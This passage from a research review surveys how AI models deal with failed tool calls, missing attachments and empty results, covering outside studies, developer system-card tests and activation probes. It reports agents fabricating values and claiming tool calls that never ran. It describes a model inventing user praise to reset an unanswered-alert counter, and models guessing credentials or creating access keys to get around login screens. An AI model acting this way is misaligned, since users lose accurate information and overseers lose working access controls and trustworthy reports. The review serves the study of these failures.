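*DeclineCraft* (2026) found that searching more does not always help models abstain when they should. Across 40 configurations, models correctly abstained an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval, 56.4% after a single search and 46.4% when they could search repeatedly. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search about an unfamiliar creature or object, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes, monsters in the game Minecraft. Repeated searching also adds text to the context, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the extra searches.

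A search tool usually returns its closest matches however poor they are, so a failed search looks like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what models do when the tool reports failure instead. They took 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and deleted every passage that could answer the questions. In one condition, the tool returned its best remaining matches. In another, it reported that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table averages the results for the two sets of questions.

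| Model | Abstained: ordinary search | Abstained: search admits failure | Correct from memory: search admits failure | Wrong or hedged: search admits failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

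(The remaining runs ended without an answer.)

The two Qwen models evidently abstained easily once told that the search had failed. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in the test, mostly answered from memory despite the message. That is not unreasonable for facts in Wikipedia, and they were often right, but they were wrong at least as often. Memory would not help with a question about a private record.

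Search-R1, a small model trained to search, behaved worst. Its training rewarded exact answers and never rewarded "unknown". In 72% of the runs where it answered incorrectly after the tool had reported failure, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it wrote "I found out that" after four failed searches in a row.

The form of the tool's message also affected how often the models abstained. Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 abstained an average of 21% of the time with ordinary search, 70% when the tool returned an empty list, and 76% when it returned a message that it had found nothing reliable. They abstained only 24% of the time when the tool returned its usual passages with a warning of low confidence. For these models, irrelevant passages did more harm than no passages, and the warning helped little.

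Models that search for information can be very good at abstaining when it is missing, if they are told to. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) tested ways for a chatbot to remember a user's past conversations, and included questions about topics that had never come up. A version that searched the conversations, with an instruction to say no if the results were irrelevant, abstained on 99% of these questions. A version trained on the conversations abstained on 8.7%, or 53.3% with the same instruction. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the search itself, which gave the model a visible sign that nothing matched. These topics were entirely absent, which is easier to spot than a single fact missing from a passage.

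### Tools that return an error, nothing or a wrong value

Researchers study how agents handle bad tool results through *fault injection*, deliberately removing or damaging inputs to see how a system responds. *Tools Fail* (2024) was an early study of silent errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. Its two settings were a faulty calculator and planning for a robot or similar agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reports that the models often accepted the wrong outputs, though a short warning in the prompt helped.

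Kraishan then tested longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, with six models and 1,920 runs. When a tool returned an explicit error, agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%, they treated it as a problem 58.8% of the time. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of cases in which the call had worked. If they would have reported problems at that rate whether or not the value was wrong, they noticed about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). Most of the wrong values had arrived in full and were readable, so checking for missing or unreadable results would not have caught them.

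Such values also occur outside laboratories. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured silent failures in 15 real services. In its leading example, an agent queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The documentation gives a slightly wrong name for one filter, so the service ignores that filter. The agent receives a count, as expected, but it includes every sample that meets the other condition.

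Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined agents' final answers to users. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, they gave a correct answer 45.6% of the time, honestly reported failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time. The rate of wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

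In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned part of the data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

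Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found almost the opposite for truncated results. They asked for a single value, such as an account balance, forced the model to call a tool and always returned something unusable. Their main analysis covers 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash under a typical set of instructions. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The overall rate was 14.1%, but it depended heavily on the type of failure:

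| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0.0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The two findings on truncation are consistent. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the input ended before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. But half a sales table still adds up to a believable total. Truncation is therefore most dangerous when the remaining input seems sufficient for a complete answer.

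The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values probably overstates the danger, because Sethi and colleagues count a reply as a fabrication if it repeats the unusable content as the answer. "Your balance is [REDACTED]" is a poor reply, but it would not mislead a user the way an invented balance would.

Instructions to be careful had mixed effects. Kraishan told two models to check each result briefly, and they noticed no more wrong values than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not when the tool had returned partial data. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This may have worked so well because the model had to decide about every result. But the faults in their test were visible to the model,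 and no instruction can reveal rows that a tool has silently dropped.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed here too. Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The experiments tested different things, so a little reasoning before each step may help an agent notice bad data even if models trained or set to reason at length are no better at it.

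Scores from such tests are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what a good response is. Kaynar and colleagues count an answer as correct if the agent gets the right result by another route. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does not credit an agent with appropriate abstention if it works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete, so a reply that passes the first test could fail this one.

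Models sometimes report using a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs of 13 models and found that the share of answers with invented tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The surrounding software was partly the cause. In 462 of 469 runs by commercial models in which no tool ran, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in a single output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request, so the answer relied on a result the model had predicted. Software that paused the model after the request would have prevented this.

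### Why an empty result is ambiguous

Suppose an agent searches a patient's record for drug allergies and receives an empty list. The record may contain no allergies, the agent may have used the wrong patient number, or a fault may have caused the service to return nothing. The list looks the same in all three cases, but "No allergies on record" is a sound answer only in the first.

How suspicious the agent should be depends on how likely a true "no matches" is. Let f be the probability that the search fails and returns nothing, and m the probability that a working search finds no match. Then

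P(search failed | empty result) = f / (f + (1 − f)m).

If 2% of searches fail in this way and half of all patients have no recorded allergies, an empty result from an allergy search means the search failed only about 4% of the time (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04). If the agent instead searches for a patient's date of birth, which is missing from only 1% of records, the figure rises to about 67% (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.67). An agent usually doesn't know how often searches fail, but it can often tell whether the information it searched for should exist.

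*Large Language Models for Page Stream Segmentation* (2024) used a real collection of scanned documents in which Tesseract, an open-source text-recognition program, had found no text on 2,785 pages. With a better program from Microsoft, only 466 pages came out blank. If the second count is right, 83% of the apparently blank pages had text on them. A model that received only Tesseract's output could not have known this.

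Researchers also differ on whether an empty result counts as a failure. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) lists "[]", "None" and "Not Found" among tool failures if the agent does not recover from them. Kaynar and colleagues describe their empty result as valid. Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication when a model interprets missing data as "none". They treat an empty result as a failure even when the tool's message is "Query executed, no rows returned", so a model that accepts that message as accurate could lose marks.

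Agents can also mistake their own failure to download a file for someone's failure to send it. In a task from *Harness-Bench* (2026), an agent had to collect documents from several people and remind anyone who had not sent theirs. It failed to download one person's attachment. Because the file was not in its folder, the agent recorded the document as missing and sent that person a reminder.

A non-empty result can be similarly ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) considers a lookup that returns only the first matching record. Its output is the same whether one record matches or several, so an agent can't tell whether it has found the right customer or one of two with the same name. A full list or a count would show whether there were other matches. But a count of zero is as ambiguous as an empty list unless the tool also reports that the search ran properly and where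 it looked.

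## What developers find when they test their own models

Unlike outsiders, developers testing a model can read its private reasoning, know what went into its training, and can change the training if the results are bad. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their findings in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Both companies have tested what their models do when part of a request is missing.

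### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's earlier reasoning models invented answers when a tool was unreliable or an image was missing. To correct this in gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came from settings in which earlier models had done badly:

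- coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access;
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes;
- requests with important content removed, such as a question about an image without the image.

Ahmed and colleagues' Proposition 2 assumes that incomplete requests like these are absent from training. The reward also addresses the incentive to guess. OpenAI suggests that models learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, and a grader that can't tell an invented answer from a real one will reward the invented one.

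OpenAI measured the result as a rate of *deception*, counting a reply as deceptive if the model "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took", whether or not it intends to mislead. Suppose a user asks for the highest value in a chart that never arrived. If the model reasons that there is no chart, guesses 40 and replies "The chart peaks at 40", it has misrepresented its reasoning. If its reasoning never mentions the missing chart, the same reply presumably still counts, because it presents 40 as a reading from the chart. A bare "40" is harder to classify because it doesn't state where the number came from.

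To test how its models handle missing images, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a public set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its earlier model o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When browsing tools were broken, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In coding tasks, the rates were 47% and 17%, and gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on 10 of 11 types of obstacle.

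The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. Failures therefore fell by about a sixth, whereas deceptive replies about missing charts fell by nine tenths. The training seems to have helped most with the kinds of failure it targeted, although many AbstentionBench questions do not involve missing input.

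The browsing result may also apply only to failures visible to the model, such as a disabled tool or an error code. If OpenAI broke the tools in the same ways for the test as for the training, the 11% is weak evidence about how the model handles searches that return readable but useless passages. Such passages misled many of the models that Chandradevan and colleagues tested.

These results are for gpt-5-thinking, but when GPT-5 launched, a faster model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that models without readable reasoning may have similar problems, which are much harder to study.

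OpenAI also used an automated monitor to check the models' reasoning for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged 4.8% of replies from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies.

The 2.1% covers every kind of deception, including minor ones such as leaving out citations that the system prompt required. It is a poor guide to how the model handles missing inputs because most real requests are presumably complete. If one request in 200 lacked its attachment and the model invented an answer every time, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

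### Anthropic's missing tools and attachments

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) describes a test of "input hallucinations" with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no tool for this is connected. In the other, part of the prompt is missing. The user may mention an attachment without including it, leave a template placeholder unfilled, or refer to an earlier conversation that never happened. The model should point out the missing tool or ask for the missing content.

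Anthropic's staff also read some of the replies. Earlier models had often written out fake tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had run. The staff reported that Mythos Preview "consistently stated that it lacked the tool" and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. "Consistently" is too strong, because Anthropic later scored the model at 85% on this set, so it failed about 75 of the 500 prompts.

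Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, renames the test "missing-context hallucinations", a term the company had previously used only for the second set. It reports the share of replies *without* a hallucination, so a score of 92% means that 8% of replies failed. The Mythos Preview card had charted the share with a hallucination. On the tool prompts, a reply fails if it makes up a tool's output and leads the user to believe that the tool ran.

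Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 9, 2026) gives scores for four models. The table shows these scores as failure rates and includes OpenAI's results.

| Model | Date | Failed when a tool was missing or broken | Failed when content was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 61% | 87% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 11% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 15% | 6% |
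| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 13% | 18% |

The OpenAI rows show deception rates with broken browsing tools and with CharXiv's images removed, and the Claude rows show hallucination rates on Anthropic's two sets. The prompts and the definitions of failure differ, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and should behave much the same, except when its safety filters pass a request to Opus 4.8.

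With 500 prompts in each set, chance could shift a Claude score by two or three percentage points in either direction, so the first three Claude models are hard to rank on missing content. Mythos 5 is clearly worse, with twice the failure rate of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 tending to attempt an answer rather than decline. The same tendency increased its share of correct answers to factual questions, on which it beat Opus 4.8. Kalai and colleagues describe this trade-off, but it may not fully explain the result, because Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview when a tool was missing but three times worse when content was missing.

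To make the test difficult, Anthropic selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, and it warns that this makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it should in the comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, but never on the same ones. If a test used only the first model's failures, that model would fail every time and the second would never fail, though neither is better overall. In April Anthropic applied the warning to both sets of prompts, but the later cards mention it only for the missing tools. Comparisons among the later models are fairer, but because of how the prompts were selected, the failure rates don't estimate how often these models invent missing inputs in everyday use.

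Like Phantom-0, Anthropic's two sets and OpenAI's image-free CharXiv questions do not measure false abstention, because every prompt is missing something. Ordinary benchmarks check for it indirectly, since a model that often asked for files it already had would lose points.

### How the test changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports a different measure, an "input hallucination" score that is one of several dozen from an automated audit. Its section on hallucinations does not include the two sets of prompts.

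In the audit, one model investigates the tested model by putting it through simulated situations with invented users, tools and files, and another model judges the conversations. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations for each tested model. Its new definition of input hallucination is "hallucinating or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". This includes misreading a file that the model has, which is a different error from describing one that never arrived.

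Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous models. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the model improves on Mythos 5's poor result on prompts with missing content. Mythos 5 was the judge, and it scored every conversation on nearly every measure, including those with no missing input, so Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models. Mythos 5 had failed on 18% of the prompts with missing content, so it might overlook the same mistakes in another model's replies, although judging a finished conversation is a different task from answering a user.

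Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. This too is a broad judgement, and it could be true of a model that misreads fewer files but is no better at noticing when one is missing.

While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found at least one clear input hallucination. Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter to zero. Anthropic places this among erratic and fairly harmless behaviours found in fewer than 0.001% of completions. However, such a count is presumably meant to show that nobody is responding, which the invented message hid.

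### Data with gaps

Anthropic has also tested inputs with missing parts. In one evaluation, it gives the model a small program and asks it to analyze a dataset in which some values are missing or faulty. The program may handle these values badly, for example by replacing broken measurements with zeros. According to Anthropic, the main failure was that a model detected the problem but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 did this especially often, and Opus 4.8 was the first model never to report a false number in this evaluation.

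In one example, 2 of 42 user records had no age and the program counted both as zero, which lowered the mean age from 37.0 to 35.2 years. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation, told the user about the change and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 kept the zeros as an existing "convention", but told the user that they lowered the result and offered to change them.

Both replies alert the user to the gap. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 identified the problem in every case, as Opus 4.8 had, though Mythos 5 was less explicit that these were mistakes. The company calls these evaluations relatively simple "toy" tests. An empty age field is also easier to notice than rows that never arrived, like those missing from Kaynar and colleagues' sales table.

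### When training rewards a workaround

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Anthropic found that some of its own training did nearly the opposite. When it trained Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer through its graphical interface, a small fraction of tasks opened on a login screen without supplying the credentials. The useful response would be to ask for them, but these tasks rewarded models for guessing common combinations, such as "admin" and "admin123", or in extreme cases for creating new access keys to get around the login.

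Anthropic then tested its models in environments that did not have this fault during training. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. A wider review found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such exploits or made them possible. Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training and added others that discourage the behaviour.

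A model that guesses a password doesn't claim that the user supplied one, so the guess is not an input hallucination. It still complicates the remedy suggested by Proposition 2, which is to train on tasks with missing inputs. The login tasks had missing inputs, but the reward favoured carrying on without them. If a grader gives credit for reaching the goal by any route, adding more incomplete tasks could make a model less likely to ask for what is missing.

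### Whether these scores fit the outside results

Outside researchers have found much higher failure rates than developers have. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking deceived users in 9% of cases where charts were missing, but GPT-5.1, a later model, had a mirage rate of 81% on Phantom-0. Older Claude models correctly handled more than 80% of Anthropic's prompts with missing content, but in Han and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a missing image only 3.0% of the time.

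Lenient grading by OpenAI probably does not explain the difference. By OpenAI's own measure, o3 gave deceptive replies to 87% of the questions with missing charts, about as bad as the results from outside testers. The classifier can evidently detect invented charts, though it may miss other things.

The choice of questions probably explains part of it. Questions about a particular chart resemble questions about a scanned document, and the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested reported a missing page far more often than a missing microscope image. Anthropic's prompts may be easier still, because some contain visible evidence of the problem, such as an unfilled placeholder, whereas a question about "this chest X-ray" has the same wording whether or not the X-ray arrived.

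Instructions also affect how models respond. Han and colleagues' prompts pressed the models to answer, and their strict scoring makes the results look worse than a mirage rate would. Opus 5.5 also refused often, which left it fewer chances to report a missing image. But the basic version of Phantom-0 didn't press models to answer, so the instructions can't explain GPT-5.1's result there.

The remaining possible explanations are the training and the settings. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing content and gave a question about an unavailable image as its example, so the CharXiv test closely matches that training. The model may have learned to recognise missing images mainly in similar questions. Alternatively, the outside researchers may have run GPT-5.1 with less reasoning than OpenAI allowed gpt-5-thinking, giving it less opportunity to detect that the image was missing.

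The fall from 87% to 9% is still good evidence that training can change this behaviour, because both models were given the same test and the change is far too large to be chance. It is weak evidence about how often GPT-5 invents images in general. Han and colleagues' results for newer models suggest that the improvement carries over only partly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported missing images far more often than Google's models did, but less than half the time, well below the rate OpenAI's figure might suggest.

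Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's test without its prompts, but they could repeat most of OpenAI's, since CharXiv is public and removing the images is easy. Running the same model on Phantom-0 and the image-free CharXiv questions, with the same settings and grader, would show how much of the difference comes from the questions.

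## What probes of the model's internal activity show

Readers often can't tell from a reply alone whether an answer about a real X-ray is based on the X-ray, because a guess and a careful reading can produce the same words. Researchers who can see a model's internal activity can look for a difference there. If they found a reliable one, software could monitor it and withhold answers that aren't based on the input.

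### How a probe works

As a model processes its context, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, without changing the model itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

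p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1, then the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a probe can easily pick up coincidental patterns in its training data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on construction sites, took a common precaution against this. Its 710 test images formed 355 pairs, and it kept both images of a pair together in either the probe's training set or its test set, so no probe could succeed by recognising a scene it had been trained on.

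The same study notes that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A model's activations could differ clearly when an X-ray is missing, and the model could still describe one. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Answers that stay the same without the image

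In *Mirage Probes*, researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere asked whether a mirage can also occur when the image is present, with the model giving the same answer it would have given without the image. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each benchmark question four times without changing its meaning. The model under test then answered all five versions, with and without the image.

The researchers labelled each answer given with the image by comparing it with the answer given without it:

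- The answer was mirage-like if both answers reached the same conclusion in similar words.
- It was not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said that it was unsure or could not answer.
- It was ambiguous, and left out, if the model answered confidently both times but the answers differed.

"Similar words" meant a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts. "The lungs are clear" and "The lungs are clear bilaterally" share four words, so their similarity is 4 / (√4 × √5) = 0.89.

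When the five versions of a question produced both kinds of answer, the researchers paired one of each. The two answers in a pair concerned the same image and almost the same question, so a probe could not learn to separate them by topic.

The researchers reported results for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. They dropped a third, GLM-4.6-flash, because without images it expressed doubt too rarely to supply enough examples. They dropped the MicroVQA questions for the same reason. The remaining questions came from MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA and VQA-RAD, which covers radiology images.

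The table gives accuracy on the three benchmarks combined. The probes in the table read the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds its output to. The researchers also trained a classifier on only the words of the answer, to check whether the probes had merely learned differences in wording.

| What the classifier read | Ovis, trained on pairs | Qwen, trained on pairs | Ovis, trained on all examples | Qwen, trained on all examples |
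|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| Words of the answer | 64.9% | 52.2% | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| Change in activations when the image is added | 91.8% | 77.4% | 92.1% | 84.4% |

For the classifiers trained on pairs, half the test answers were mirage-like, so guessing would score 50%. The ordinary linear probes beat both guessing and the word classifier, which suggests the activations contain information beyond the wording. But the margin over the word classifier was only 7 to 9 points, and each test set had at most 100 answers. With the larger, unpaired training sets, the word classifier did better than the linear probe. The researchers suspect that probes trained on those sets often picked up surface cues too.

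Even the better of the two, with 72.2% accuracy on evenly split data, would make a poor safeguard because it gets more than one answer in four wrong. It also uses activations from the finished answer, so it could block a reply from reaching the user only after the model had written it.

### Why the highest scores do not describe a detector

The probes in the last row scored much higher, but they had more to work with. For each example, the researchers ran the model with and without the image and subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

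Δh = h(with image) − h(without image).

Anyone using this probe would therefore have to run every request a second time without the image. That run also reveals most of what the probe is meant to predict, because the researchers used the answers given without images to assign the labels. If the model writes "I can't see an image" in that run, the example is labelled as not mirage-like, and the activations will probably reflect the refusal. Someone with both answers could apply the labelling rule directly instead of using the probe.

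The method also fails when the image is missing from the start. Both runs then have the same context, so Δh is zero for every request and the probe always gives the same result. At best, the method can help determine whether an image that arrived affected the answer.

The ordinary probes are also limited because their labels are inferred from wording. A model might examine a normal X-ray and report no fracture, then guess and give the same report when the X-ray is removed. The rule would label the first answer mirage-like even though the model used the X-ray. The rule can also make the opposite mistake, because a model that asks for a missing image may still ignore one it receives.

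The researchers rejected two other labelling rules because they made the probes much less accurate. One of those rules counted ambiguous answers as mirage-like. A working detector would have to handle such answers, so leaving them out makes the task easier. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also points out that the study never gave the models a wrong image, so its probes provide little evidence about relevance.

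### Two proposed mechanisms

*Mirage Probes* proposes two causes of mirages. One is *textual bias*, where the model works out its answer from the wording alone. The other is a *spurious image*, where the question leads the model to form false visual content internally and answer as if it were looking at an image. The second idea resembles Ahmed and colleagues' supposition that a model averages over the images a question makes likely.

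If wording is the cause, developers could remove questions that give away their answers. The researchers expect that this would not prevent spurious images, and that preventing those would require changing the model's internal representations.

The researchers' first piece of evidence is that the probes did best on VQA-RAD. Linear probes trained on pairs from that benchmark reached 75% for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 57% to 68% on the other two benchmarks. For Qwen, training on all three together gave only 61.2%. The researchers reason that VQA-RAD's short questions contain few clues, so its mirages mostly involve spurious images. The other benchmarks, they argue, mix the two mechanisms, which makes the probe less accurate.

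GPT-5-mini then judged whether a person would need the image to answer each question. For VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirage-like answers were to questions that needed it, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. However, 99% of VQA-RAD's other answers were also to such questions. The figures show that VQA-RAD depends on its images more than the other benchmarks do, but not that its questions needing the image were more likely to get mirage-like answers.

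A more direct check went against the simplest version of the idea. If mixing two mechanisms confuses the probes, separating the questions by whether a person needs the image should help. The researchers did this for MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They concluded that what a person needs the image for differs from what a model needs it for, and introduced a measure based on the model's own probabilities, the Prior Harnessing Index:

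PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

A positive value means that the question's text makes the correct answer more likely. Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, the text multiplied the correct answer's probability by about 3.3, 1.3 and 0.7. VQA-RAD's text therefore did not help the model on average, as the hypothesis predicts. But the other two benchmarks are multiple-choice, and listing the correct answer among the options could alone raise its probability, even if the model could infer nothing about the subject.

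The hypothesis also predicts that mirages on VQA-RAD should tend to occur with low PHI values, and they do, with a moderate correlation of −0.36. The correlation on MMMU-Pro is fairly similar, at −0.23.

Probes detected no signal in the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image before the language model receives it. The two answers in a pair share an image, so the encoder's output is the same for both. A false image might still form later, in the language model, so the lack of signal in the encoder isn't evidence against spurious images.

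The evidence fits the two mechanisms but doesn't establish them. The researchers call the split a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work. One such test is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. If copying the activations that supposedly represent a false image of a fracture into a run about a different X-ray made the model report that fracture, the case for spurious images would be much stronger.

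### Predicting errors before the answer begins

A probe would be more useful if it worked before the model started writing. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on activations that eight vision-language models had computed by the end of the question. It used 10,000 questions with images, and GPT-4 judged which answers contained hallucinations. On a sample of 200, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus 97% of the time.

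The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. Probes on the vision encoder's output averaged 0.69 across the eight models. Probes on the last token of the question, where the model has combined the image and the text, averaged 0.87. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC at that token rose from 0.72 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last.

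An AUROC of 0.87 still allows many false alarms. If the risk scores of hallucinated and sound answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations will also flag about 23% of sound answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, roughly the average rate in this study, the probe would flag 80 of them along with about 200 sound answers. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the software sent flagged questions to a stronger model, which Kogilathota and colleagues suggest as an alternative to declining them.

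Part of the score may come from the probe learning which types of question are risky, since hallucination rates ranged from 6% for one type to 47% for questions about time and video. Within single types, the average AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for all questions together. It was lowest for time and video, where the high hallucination rate would have made a warning most useful.

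*HALP* shows that a model's activations can help predict its errors about images it has received. Kogilathota and colleagues describe no test with the image removed, so a missing X-ray might produce a high risk score, but these results don't show whether it would.

A detector can look accurate without responding to the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) examined seven methods for finding invented objects in image captions. Five of them used internal activity. Models tend to invent more objects later in a caption, and predicting inventions from a word's position alone gave an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best of the seven methods.

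The researchers then kept the captions but replaced the images with a blank grey one. A detector that depends on the image should then do no better than chance. Two methods based on attention, the model's weighting of earlier tokens, barely got worse on LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the main models tested, because they had mostly been tracking word position. When the researchers asked that model to describe the smallest objects first, both methods fell almost to chance.

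### How a model declines questions about unfamiliar names

The strongest evidence that an internal signal affects whether a model answers comes from questions about people and other named things. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name. Adjusting the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

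In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model replied that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. With a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers.

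The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. His familiar name had apparently weakened the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the model eventually refused to answer.

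This evidence is causal, unlike the evidence from *Mirage Probes*, but the account is incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

When an X-ray is missing, familiar terms such as "chest X-ray" and "fracture" might suppress the model's default refusal, as Karpathy's name did. This is speculation, since Anthropic's experiment used text questions about names and did not involve missing files.

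### Whether a missing input leaves a usable signal

Nobody seems to have demonstrated a comparable signal for missing inputs, one that reliably distinguishes them from valid inputs and affects whether the model answers. The closest results concern images that the model received but that were altered or did not match the question.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes linear probes trained to tell altered images from the originals using the output of vision encoders. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on a control set but did worse on images that a model had shown little sensitivity to. Some signs of alteration are therefore available early in processing, though a probe trained on one kind of damage may miss another.

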